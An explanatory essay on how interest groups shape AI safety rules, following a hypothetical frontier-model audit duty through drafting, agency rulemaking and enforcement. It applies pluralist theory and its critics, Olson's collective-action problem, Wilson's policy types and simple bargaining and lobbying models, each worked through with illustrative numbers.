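# Interest groups and AI safety rules: whose interests are represented

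## How AI safety rules are made and which groups take part

AI safety rules are the statutes, agency regulations, codes of practice and technical standards meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some are binding and others are voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) treats the European Union's AI Act as the most prominent of these instruments worldwide. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most capable models. Congress had not passed a comprehensive national law by early December 2026.

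Legislators and officials write AI safety rules, usually with interest groups involved. Interest groups are organisations that try to influence public rules without seeking office themselves. They include single companies as well as associations and charities, and they offer draft text, supply evidence and bring lawsuits. Developers are companies that train AI models, and frontier developers train the most capable ones. Deployers are businesses and public bodies that use an AI system built on someone else's model. Group pluralism is the theory that competition and bargaining among many interest groups produce acceptable public policy. Whether the theory holds for AI safety depends a good deal on which groups take part at each stage of rulemaking.

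### One audit duty, from bill to enforcement

Suppose a legislator wants to require every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check its safety work. Illinois enacted a similar requirement in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains another.

Groups can act on the duty before any bill exists. They can help decide who is elected to the legislature, for instance through a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They can also write the first draft of a bill, which sets the terms that everyone else then has to argue against. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, the developer Anthropic has shared its own federal bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Department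 of Commerce would regularly review each large developer, and only that department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge.

Sponsors sometimes publish a draft bill to collect objections, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, which combined audits with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named labour unions and consumer advocates in its account of the reaction, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The June draft, as Cybersecurity Dive described it, would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to check that their safety procedures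 were adequate. The bill that the sponsors introduced in July keeps that requirement for "very large" developers and requires a yearly compliance audit for the tier below. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a co-sponsor credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, but this does not show whose input changed which provisions.

A group that opposes a bill only needs to stop it at one stage of the legislative process. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah frontier AI bill that cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The White House is a government office, but any group with influence over a majority leader can try to stop a bill the same way.

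Bargaining over a bill also depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no bargain is reached. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the federal bill as referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no later action. If the bill dies there, the Illinois audit duty remains. As introduced, the bill would end that duty as a separate requirement through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject. A developer that fears a different audit in every state therefore has a reason to accept a federal one. That trade became less attractive to developers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that Lieu, newly elected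 to the House Democratic leadership, would reject any bill that stops states from going further.

The effect of an audit requirement depends on the statute's exact wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly third-party audits, starting in January 2028, for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenues above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the findings, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving them.

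The audit covers only the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. A developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. Interest groups fight over such wording through amendments and, after the final vote, by pressing the governor or president to sign or veto the bill.

At the next stage an agency fills in what the legislature left open. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules on the minimum content of developers' plans and on the licensing of verifiers. The Under Secretary would use notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide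 to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) sets out the steps, and they offer more openings than the name suggests:

- Before proposing anything, the agency may talk informally with interested organisations, receive petitions, or invite groups to negotiate a text together.
- A White House office reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them, and again before it makes them final.
- Anyone may comment on the published proposal, usually for 30 to 60 days.
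- The agency answers the major criticisms when it issues the final rule. It must reason from the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion, and it may not decide by counting comments for and against.

A group that submits data has an advantage over one that submits signatures. Groups that lose can petition the agency to change the rule, or go to court.

Even a detailed rule would leave technical questions open, such as what an auditor should measure. The Illinois statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these have yet to be settled for frontier AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, proposed at a December 2026 panel drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The EU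 relies on harmonised standards and on the Code of Practice of July 2025. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The code is voluntary, and providers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Groups take part at this stage by getting their experts involved in the drafting.

In the last stage, enforcement, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law gives private persons no right to sue. Residents can report safety incidents, but the law requires officials to review only developers' reports and lets them choose whether to review the public's. Advocacy groups can still press the attorney general to act, while companies deal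 with the regulator routinely. That contact is one reason for concern about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads a rule or regulator to serve the industry against the public interest. There is a similar worry about auditors. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the December panel, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The federal bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

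### The parties and their stakes

An interest is concentrated when a group has few members and each has a large stake. It is diffuse when very many people each have a small or uncertain stake. A strict audit requirement affects both kinds of interest, and most parties could gain from it in one respect and lose in another.

| Party | Possible gain from a strict audit | Possible loss | Organised? |
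|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Public trust; one known duty in place of several | Fees, delay, exposed secrets, fines | Yes, singly and in trade associations |
| Chip and cloud firms | Steadier demand if fewer accidents provoke harsher rules | Lower sales if audits slow training | Yes |
| Investors | Earlier warning of hidden risks | Later or smaller returns | Yes, often through the firms they fund |
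| Deployers | Independent information about the models they buy | Higher prices, later access | Large ones yes, small ones thinly |
| Consumers | Fewer harmful failures | Dearer or slower products | Thinly, through consumer associations |
| Workers | Safer tools at work; cover for staff who report dangers | Jobs that depend on fast AI growth | Where unions exist |
| Authors and artists | Some light on training data, if the audit extends to it | Attention drawn away from copyright | Partly, through guilds and publishers |
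| Safety organisations | Progress on their main aim | A weak audit that forestalls a stronger one | Yes, with staff more than members |
| Rights organisations | A precedent for outside scrutiny | Less attention to privacy and discrimination | Yes |
| People abroad | Safer models, since the same models cross borders | Costs and risks set by a government they cannot vote out | Barely, in the country that makes the rule |
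| Future people | A lower chance of lasting catastrophe | Benefits that slower development postpones | No |

The table makes each group look more uniform than it is. Business groups, for example, disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues mention one association of business leaders, the Leadership Now Project, that wants mandatory incident reporting and government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Well-organised interests can also act quickly, while small deployers and consumers have no comparable organisation. Within weeks of the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, the chipmaker Nvidia was seeking Democratic lobbyists ahead of its chief executive's testimony in early December.

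The EU's AI Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. An American user may therefore benefit from a European rule that American voters had no part in making, and may also bear its costs.

Requiring audits also creates a new interest group. Licensed auditors would earn their living from the rule, so they would have reason to favour more auditing whether or not it made anyone safer.

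### Who speaks for whom

Few of the people listed in the table will speak directly to a legislator or an agency. Others speak for them, and their grounds for doing so vary widely.

The most familiar representatives are those chosen by the people they represent, such as state legislators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes authorisation, the process by which a representative obtains the position, from accountability, the constituents' ability to punish the representative or, on another reading, to demand an explanation. Elections provide both, but when an election is decided on many other issues, voters have little control over how a legislator votes on audit rules.

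An organisation answerable to members has a narrower mandate. Members of a union or trade association can usually elect its officers, or stop paying and leave, so it has a fair claim to speak for them. That accountability alone does not entitle it to speak for anyone else. When a union tells a committee what "workers" want from AI, for example, it is also speaking for many people who never joined.

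For those people, the union is a self-appointed representative, a person or group that claims to speak for others who did not choose it. *Self-Authorized Representatives* (Montanaro, 2008) observed that a growing number of people and groups claim to represent others without formal authorisation. Many safety and rights organisations do this. The public they speak for did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them, though their donors can constrain them by withdrawing money.

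Some people come to speak for a group over their own protests or without knowing it, as Salkin (2021) points out in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. In her later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an audience confers the role by treating someone's words as the group's words. A committee chair does something similar when asking a safety researcher what the public fears. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin acknowledges the charge that informal representatives are unauthorised and unaccountable, but she also calls them a possible lifeline for groups that would otherwise have no say.

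Two public arrangements are meant to fill the same gap. A public advocate is a publicly funded office whose duty is to argue for consumers or the public before a regulator. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The advocate's standing comes from law and the assembly's from random selection. Both have stronger standing than a self-appointed group, although the people concerned did not choose them.

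### Three tests of fairness

People who call an AI safety rule unfair may mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three tests apart.

In a fair process, the people affected are heard before the decision is made. Notice and comment is meant to ensure this, but permission to comment does little to achieve it if most of those people never learn that a proposal exists.

The test of fair weighting is whether similar interests count equally in the result. The ban on deciding by the number of comments is compatible with this test, which applies to interests, and counting comments would mostly favour whoever can organise letters. The test is hard to apply when the interests differ in kind, as when one side could lose money and the other could be injured. The federal bill raises a further difficulty because it treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh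 its catastrophic risk. That standard compares totals and does not address whether the people who benefit are the same people who bear the risk.

Representation is accountable when the people represented can object to what their representative says, or replace the representative. Elected legislators are accountable to voters, at least at elections. A self-appointed representative may be partly accountable if it publishes its positions and answers complaints from the people it claims to speak for. Future people cannot object to or replace anyone who speaks for them.

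A rule can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an agency must decide how much of each audit report developers may black out. Heavy redaction would save developers $10 million a year in trade secrets, but it would cost the hospitals that use their models $40 million a year in failures that full reports would have helped them avoid. The agency publishes its proposal, takes comments for 60 days and answers both sides in writing. It then allows heavy redaction because the developers submitted an engineering study and the hospitals had no figures. The process was fair, since everyone with money at stake got a hearing and a reply, but the agency weighed the interests unfairly by giving a $10 million loss more weight than a $40 million loss of the same kind. If a charity that no patient chose had argued for the patients, it would still be doubtful whether they had accountable representation,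 even if the charity had won.

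## What group pluralism claims and when bargaining among groups is fair

Group pluralists expect groups that lose unfairly to get decisions corrected often enough that policy is acceptable over time, even if many single decisions are unfair. For example, hospitals that lose a ruling because they presented no figures can commission a study, find allies and petition the agency to reopen the rule. The pluralist case draws on writers who disagreed about whether organised groups are a danger or a safeguard.

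### The case for letting groups compete

In *The Federalist 10*, James Madison (1787) warned against factions, which he defined as groups of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He thought a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, and he rejected both. He considered unequal property the most durable cause, since it set creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers. A legislature that votes on debts includes both creditors and debtors, so it is judging its own case. Madison did not expect wise rulers to settle such conflicts, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

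He therefore looked for ways to control the effects. If a faction is a minority, the majority can outvote it. A majority faction is harder to stop, and his remedy was a large republic. A larger territory takes in more interests, so most people are less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest. If they do share one, they will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together.

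Both parts of this argument have a weakness when applied to AI safety. A majority can outvote a minority only if its members notice the issue and care about it when they vote. The obstacles that keep an oppressive majority from acting together also hinder a harmless one, such as the millions of people who would each gain a little from audited models.

David Truman, an American political scientist, treated groups as a source of stability in *The Governmental Process* (1951). Most people belong to several groups with different aims. An engineer at an AI company may also belong to a union and have children at a school that uses the company's software, so the company's trade association cannot count on her support for everything. Truman thought this overlapping membership kept any one group from growing too strong. He thought unorganised interests, which he called potential groups, also mattered,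 because the people who share such an interest may organise if officials harm it badly enough. Officials who foresee this have a reason to hold back.

Robert Dahl gave the theory its best-known evidence. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he argued that majorities seldom rule in any strong sense, and that elections and party competition instead force leaders to attend to many minorities. Money is only one political resource, and a group with a large popular following can sometimes defeat a richer one. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he tested whether a single elite ran New Haven, Connecticut, by tracing whose proposals succeeded in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues. Dahl claimed that influence did not accumulate, so winning on schools did not bring control over redevelopment, but he did not claim that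 all groups had equal weight.

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the related argument that the best answer to economic power in markets was to build countervailing power, as trade unions do against employers and chain stores do against big food companies. He thought government should often help the weaker side build it. In other books, according to *Galbraith and Economic Power*, a study of his changing views, he also looked to scientists and managers inside large firms, or to the government itself. A strong buyer bargains mainly for itself, so a hospital chain that negotiates a lower price for an AI system may do nothing for people whom the same system injures elsewhere.

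### What the critics objected to

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider complained about who takes part in pluralist politics. In the pluralist heaven, he wrote, "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and probably about 90 per cent of people cannot get into the pressure system (quoted on Quotewise). The 90 per cent figure was a guess, but later research supports the general point. *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), by Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, combines evidence on individuals and on organised interests active in Washington. According to Boston College, it shows how large and persistent class differences in political voice are.

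Schattschneider also thought that the scope of a conflict often decides its outcome. According to Wikisum's summary of *The Semisovereign People*, groups that want to change the balance of power take a private quarrel into the legislature, and much depends on whether they manage to widen it. On this view, a developer content with weak audit terms would prefer to settle them in a technical committee, while a safety organisation would prefer a televised hearing. SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions* also quotes his remark that whoever decides what the game is about decides who can get into it. If officials define auditing as an engineering problem, they will invite engineers and may not think to invite nurses.

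Pluralists answered that people in a democracy are free to organise and to vote, and that those who do neither may be satisfied. That inference is plausible when people can feel an injury and trace it to a cause, but much less so when the injury is a slightly higher chance of a future accident. The economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group have little reason to contribute to organising even when they know their interest. Schattschneider put more faith in political parties, which need majorities and so have a reason to court people no group represents.

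Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz questioned Dahl's method of studying decisions because it overlooks issues that never come up for decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) described "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The two also argued that looking only at decisions can prejudge the result. If researchers assume that everyone who takes part in a decision has some power, they must conclude that a farmer who sells a thousandth of one per cent of the wheat supply has power over its price, and they will find power widely spread wherever they look.

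A record of wins can also mislead. As Bachrach and Baratz pointed out, a president who sends Congress only bills it will like may see all of them pass, but this does not show power over Congress. A safety organisation that asks only for what developers have already accepted would have an equally good record. If a sponsor expects a veto and so drops an audit clause before introducing her bill, no vote will record the defeat.

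*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that this approach does not help empirical research, partly because it fails to separate covert control from the general bias of a political system. The objection has some merit, since a critic could call anything missing from the agenda a nondecision, including things that nobody wanted. The problem is smaller where drafts survive, because researchers can compare an early draft with the bill as introduced and ask the drafters why a clause disappeared.

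Theodore Lowi accepted that groups bargain, but he objected to governments treating their bargains as a substitute for law, a practice he called interest-group liberalism. Lowi (1967), in *The Public Philosophy*, noted that many pluralists denied there was any public interest beyond what results when groups interact, because they wanted to keep their science free of value judgements. He complained that modern pluralists kept the half of Madison's definition about groups united by an interest and dropped the half about harm to others. If a legislature passes a vague statute and leaves officials to settle its content with organised groups, it is hard to show that the outcome breaks the law, because the law set no standard. The Illinois audit statute runs this risk because its auditing standards are unsettled, and whoever writes them will decide much of what the law requires.

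Lowi wanted legislatures to set clearer standards, which is hard to do for AI because a prescribed test may be outdated within a year. Pluralists also denied that they held the view he attacked. In *Political Group Analysis*, a later encyclopedia article, Truman rejected the view that government is only a referee among groups. He listed unequal resources and the rise of new groups among the questions that narrow studies of interest groups may ignore. Accounting for these complications makes pluralism a more accurate description of politics but a weaker recommendation, because a bargain could turn out well or badly for the public if groups have unequal resources and officials have their own aims.

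Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) argues that business has influence even when it does not lobby. Business executives decide on investment, jobs and output, and a slump can bring a government down. Officials therefore have to care how business is doing, which gives it a privilege other groups lack. If a developer warns that strict audits would send its next data centre abroad, a governor has to take the warning seriously even though the developer may be bluffing. A pluralist can reply that companies disagree among themselves, that officials also fear voters, and that American legislatures have passed costly environmental laws over industry's opposition. Those laws show that the privilege has limits, but business may still be the only group that has it.

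Dahl later accepted much of this. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he argued that corporate capitalism produces inequalities so great that they severely violate political equality. He held that the ownership and control of firms create differences in wealth, information, access to political leaders, and life chances, including those of the unborn. This argument undercuts his earlier confidence that groups with less money would usually have some other resource to make up for it.

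### Why a voluntary bargain can be unfair

Even if every group took part in the bargaining, the groups could agree on something unfair. Consent to a bargain shows only that each party prefers it to its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. A tenant whose alternative is sleeping in her car will sign a lease that a tenant with family nearby would refuse. The parties also consent only for themselves, so a developer and a hospital chain could agree on light audits that leave patients worse off.

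The mathematician John Nash worked out how disagreement points shape a bargain. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He assumed that they would not settle on a deal if another were better for both, and that removing options they would not have chosen would leave the result unchanged. If their positions were interchangeable, they would gain equally. The scale used for measuring either person's satisfaction was not to matter. Only one rule fits all these assumptions, and it tells the parties to choose the deal that maximises

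(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points. Nash set both disagreement points at zero, but the general formula allows other values by subtracting d₁ from u₁ and d₂ from u₂.

Suppose developers and the public have 10 units of benefit to divide, measured in money, and developers get x of them. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is x(10 − x). A split of 6 and 4 gives a product of 24. The product is largest, at 25, when x = 5, so each side gets 5.

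Now suppose developers can get 4 without a deal by continuing to sell unaudited models. The product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 7, so developers get 7 and the public gets 3. Each side gains 3 compared with no deal, and in that sense the formula still treats them equally.

If the parties can divide the 10 units freely, the developers' share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Each unit a party adds to its disagreement point therefore raises its share by half a unit.

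| What happens without a deal | Developers' d₁ | Public's d₂ | Developers get | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Developers sell unaudited models | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| They do so, and accidents harm the public | 4 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| Conflicting state audits eat up most of their income | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The row with accidents is the most troubling, because the public gets less from a deal on audits when it stands to suffer more from unaudited models. Nash's paper excluded this situation by covering only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. The row with state audits quantifies the trade of a federal audit for preemption of state laws, and it shows why the public would lose bargaining power if Congress removed those laws first.

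A different formula would not necessarily help. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that another set of axioms leads to another unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. With disagreement points of 4 and 0, each side could gain at most 6, so their rule also gives 7 and 3. Both solutions take the disagreement point as given.

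John Rawls objected that division according to threat advantage is not a principle of justice, because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), contrasted justice as mutual advantage, where people settle for what their bargaining power can get them, with justice as impartiality, which requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Neither philosopher would call it fair for developers to get 7 just because they could have had 4 on their own.

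Defenders of bargaining reply that an agreement is stable only if each side gets at least what it could get without one. Developers who can get 4 on their own will refuse an offer of 3 from the public. Companies that threatened not to sign the EU's Code of Practice were pointing to this kind of alternative. The reply is correct, but it justifies only giving developers at least 4. They would also have reason to keep to a deal that gave them 4.5 and the public 5.5.

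Some later models of offers and counter-offers restore the equal split when developers have to abandon the talks for good to collect their 4, because a threat to leave is not credible when staying would bring 5. If developers can keep collecting the 4 while talks continue, they get 7. A company that is not yet regulated is usually in that position. A legislature can change this by making audits a condition of selling in its market, but the drafters of a voluntary code cannot.

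### Six conditions for pluralism to work

Group pluralism is a reasonable guide to fair AI safety rules when the following six conditions on fair process and fair weighting hold at least roughly. Even if a bargain meets all six, some of the people it affects may have no way to hold their representatives to account.

1. **Every affected interest can organise.** Officials have no reason to fear a potential group that could never become an actual one. The absence of small deployers or patients from hearings is a warning sign, but they may simply be content. Surveys can help to settle this. If people hold strong views on a rule and no organisation expresses them, contentment is a poor explanation. Future people cannot meet this condition at all.

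2. **Money does not settle the result.** Dahl's early argument needed votes, numbers and expertise to be able to offset wealth. A correlation between spending and winning is weak evidence against this, because groups may spend most on fights they already expect to win. It would be more telling if similar proposals passed or failed according to which side spent more, or if legislators changed position after receiving money and could point to no new argument.

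3. **No party's outside option dominates.** In Nash's solution, a party with a better alternative gets a larger share even if its case is no stronger. Researchers can look for provisions that drafters weakened after a company threatened to leave, refuse or delay, and check whether the drafters restored them once the threat had gone. One side's ability to wait for years while the other suffers harm would also count as evidence of failure.

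4. **No side keeps the important information to itself.** Nash assumed that both parties knew each other's preferences. If a developer says that an audit would delay a model by six months and only its own staff can check, the other side cannot tell a real cost from a bluff. It is a bad sign when officials rely on estimates that nobody outside the company could examine, and a worse one when the estimates later prove wrong in the company's favour.

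5. **Group divisions cut across each other.** A group that loses today needs some prospect of finding allies among today's winners. Econlib's *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, makes a similar point about choosing the rules of politics. If people expect identifiable and permanent coalitions, they cannot genuinely agree on rules, since each can foresee which side a rule will favour. The condition fails if the same groups line up together on audits, liability, copyright and preemption, and the same side keeps losing.

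6. **The decision-maker does not depend on a participant.** Madison's objection to judges in their own cause applies to an official who hopes for a job with a developer, and Lindblom's argument extends it to a government that needs the developer's investment. A decision in the developer's favour proves little, because the developer may have had the better case. Stronger evidence would come from comparing officials who faced similar questions, if those who depended more on a company decided more often in its favour.

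## Why large groups with small individual stakes go unorganised

Group pluralism depends on affected people being able to organise. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually fail to do so even when every member agrees about what the group needs and how to get it. Each member's contribution is too small to affect whether the group succeeds, and a member who contributes nothing still benefits if it does. Self-interest therefore gives members of a large group a reason not to contribute, whereas Truman and other pluralists had assumed it would lead people with a common interest to pursue it together.

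### Who would pay for a campaign

Suppose a strict audit rule would cost five frontier developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in total. The rule would prevent accidents, which would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total, so the country would gain a net $2 billion. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign for or against the rule changes its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. For the last column below, suppose that each campaign dollar has the same effect.

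| Who might pay | Stake in the rule | Expected gain from a $10 million campaign | Gain per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $200 million | $20 million | $2 |
| One citizen | $10 | $1 | $0.0000001 |
| All citizens together | $3 billion | $300 million | $30 |

A developer can spend $10 million to gain $20 million on average, so it will pay for a campaign against the rule without waiting for the other four. No citizen would spend $10 million to gain $1. The public as a whole would get the best return in the table, and about 3.3 cents from each person would cover the cost. But collecting the money would probably cost more than 3.3 cents per person, and each person does better by not paying, because she benefits anyway if the others pay and her 3 cents achieve nothing if they don't.

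Developers can free-ride too. When one of them pays for the campaign, the other four gain $20 million each without paying. If a second $10 million campaign would shift the odds by only 4 points, it would be worth $8 million to each developer and $40 million to all five, so none would fund it alone. Olson expected small groups to do less than would be best for them for this reason. He also observed that the largest member tends to bear the cost for the rest. If one developer had $640 million at stake and the others $90 million each, only the largest would gain by funding the first campaign alone. Still, five companies can agree to share costs through a trade association, and each will notice if another stops paying.

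Olson saw two ways for a large group to organise. It can coerce people into contributing, as when a union makes membership compulsory, or it can offer a separate incentive that only contributors receive. A professional association might charge 100,000 members $200 a year for insurance and a journal, and spend $5 of each subscription on lobbying. That gives it $500,000 a year for lobbying from people who would have joined even if it never lobbied. Olson called the lobbying power of such organisations a by-product of their other activities.

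His theory concerns groups with an economic purpose. He wrote that it was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organisations, whose supporters may not be seeking anything for themselves. It is therefore better at explaining why consumers and small deployers don't organise than who gives to an AI safety charity.

The mix of lobbying organisations is roughly what Olson would predict. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on political analysis, counts 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives. About 52 per cent were corporations, trade associations or professional associations, and 4 per cent were public interest groups. But the number of public interest groups had more than doubled since 1981. A count of organisations also cannot show which of them got what they wanted.

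### Four types of politics

Olson's argument alone suggests that the audit rule would fail. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the result depends on how a policy distributes both its costs and benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, sets out Wilson's four types. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Type | Benefits | Costs | Example from AI |
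|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Audits that a few frontier developers pay for |
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | A law shielding developers from lawsuits by injured members of the public |
| Interest group | Concentrated | Concentrated | A rule on whether developers or large deployers pay when a model fails |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | A government testing institute that taxpayers fund |

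Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) describes how Wilson expected people to behave in each type of politics. In client politics, the beneficiaries keep quiet so that those who bear the costs do not organise. In interest-group politics, neither side can dominate permanently, so they settle on something like a contract and keep trying to renegotiate it, often in court. In entrepreneurial politics, a legislator can gain attention by publicising an evil and blaming a company for it. The legislator then has little reason to compromise, because doing so would weaken the bill's moral appeal. When costs and benefits are both diffuse, Gustavsson expected little conflict except over ideology.

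Most AI safety rules are examples of entrepreneurial politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds common priorities in the California, New York and Illinois measures and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that companies must bear the costs of regulation. Rules like these sometimes pass. Wilson's example was American car safety legislation, which Congress passed in the 1960s despite objections from well-organised businesses. He thought important new policies usually needed a change in opinion, which might come from a dramatic event, unusual leadership or ideas that spread through the media.

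Wilson thought amending an existing policy was different from adopting a new one, because people soon take the new powers for granted. Legislators could pass an audit law while the public was alarmed about an accident, then weaken it two years later with an amendment that only developers noticed.

The details of a rule can also change its type. If only the largest developers can afford the audits a rule requires, the rule protects them from smaller rivals, and their customers pay higher prices. The EU's data-protection law may have had a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that after the law took effect in May 2018, websites moved their business to large technology vendors that could bear the cost of compliance.

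Writers on AI disagree about which concentrated interests to worry about. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms are especially well placed to obtain laws that favour them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points instead to groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. It warns that they could lobby a central AI regulator to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. These groups are powerful, so a rule can end up too strict as well as too weak. But they would be protecting their own income, so they would help people at risk from a catastrophic failure only where those people's interests coincided with theirs.

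*Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's distinction with one between organised and unorganised groups, on the ground that politics itself decides who bears the costs. This limits how well Wilson's scheme can predict a bill's fate. A legislature could pay for the same audits with a levy on five developers or out of general taxation, and only the levy would give developers a strong reason to fight. The bill's sponsor may choose between them according to which opponents she expects to face.

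### How much organisation changes the rule

Wilson's types do not indicate how far a rule will move when only one side is organised. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model that gives a numerical answer. It concerns tariffs, but the reasoning carries over to a safety rule. Politicians in the model care about the contributions they collect, C, and about the general welfare of voters, W. They want to maximise

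C + aW

where a is the value they put on a dollar of general welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Organised groups offer contributions that depend on the policy chosen. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, show that ordinary bargaining between the government and the groups leads to the same policy, the one that gives them the largest joint benefit. An organised group's welfare therefore counts twice in the decision. It has a weight of 1 because the group will pay for it, and a further weight of a because the group's members are part of the public. Organised people get a weight of 1 + a, and unorganised people get a.

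Let s be the stringency of an audit rule, with 0 meaning no rule. Suppose the public's benefit is 8s billion dollars and the developers' cost is 4s² billion dollars. Each increase in stringency costs more than the last because the first checks are cheap and later ones delay products. General welfare is 8s − 4s², which is highest at s = 1, where the public gains $8 billion, developers lose $4 billion and the net gain is $4 billion.

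If only developers are organised, the government instead maximises

a(8s) − (1 + a)(4s²)

The best s for the government is where a little more stringency would no longer raise this total, which means 8a = 8(1 + a)s. The political outcome is therefore

s = a/(1 + a)

With a = 1, the rule is half as strict as it should be. If a share k of the public is organised, that share's benefit also gets the extra weight, and the rule is (a + k)/(1 + a) times as strict as it should be.

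| Government's concern for welfare (a) | Share of public organised (k) | Stringency (s) | Public's benefit | Developers' cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.44 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.98 | 7.84 | 3.84 | just under 4 |

When everyone is organised, politicians set the right rule even if they care only about money. Pluralists hope for this outcome, and Goldberg and Maggi note the same result for tariffs. But organising a fifth of the public closes only a fifth of the gap between 0.5 and 1.

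These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The model takes it as given which groups are organised, so it leaves out the difficulty that Olson described.
- Everyone knows the costs and benefits of each possible rule.
- Groups influence the government only through contributions, which they can tie to the policy they get.
- A dollar is worth the same to whoever gains or loses it.
- In the audit example, developers' owners are too few to count as a noticeable share of the public.

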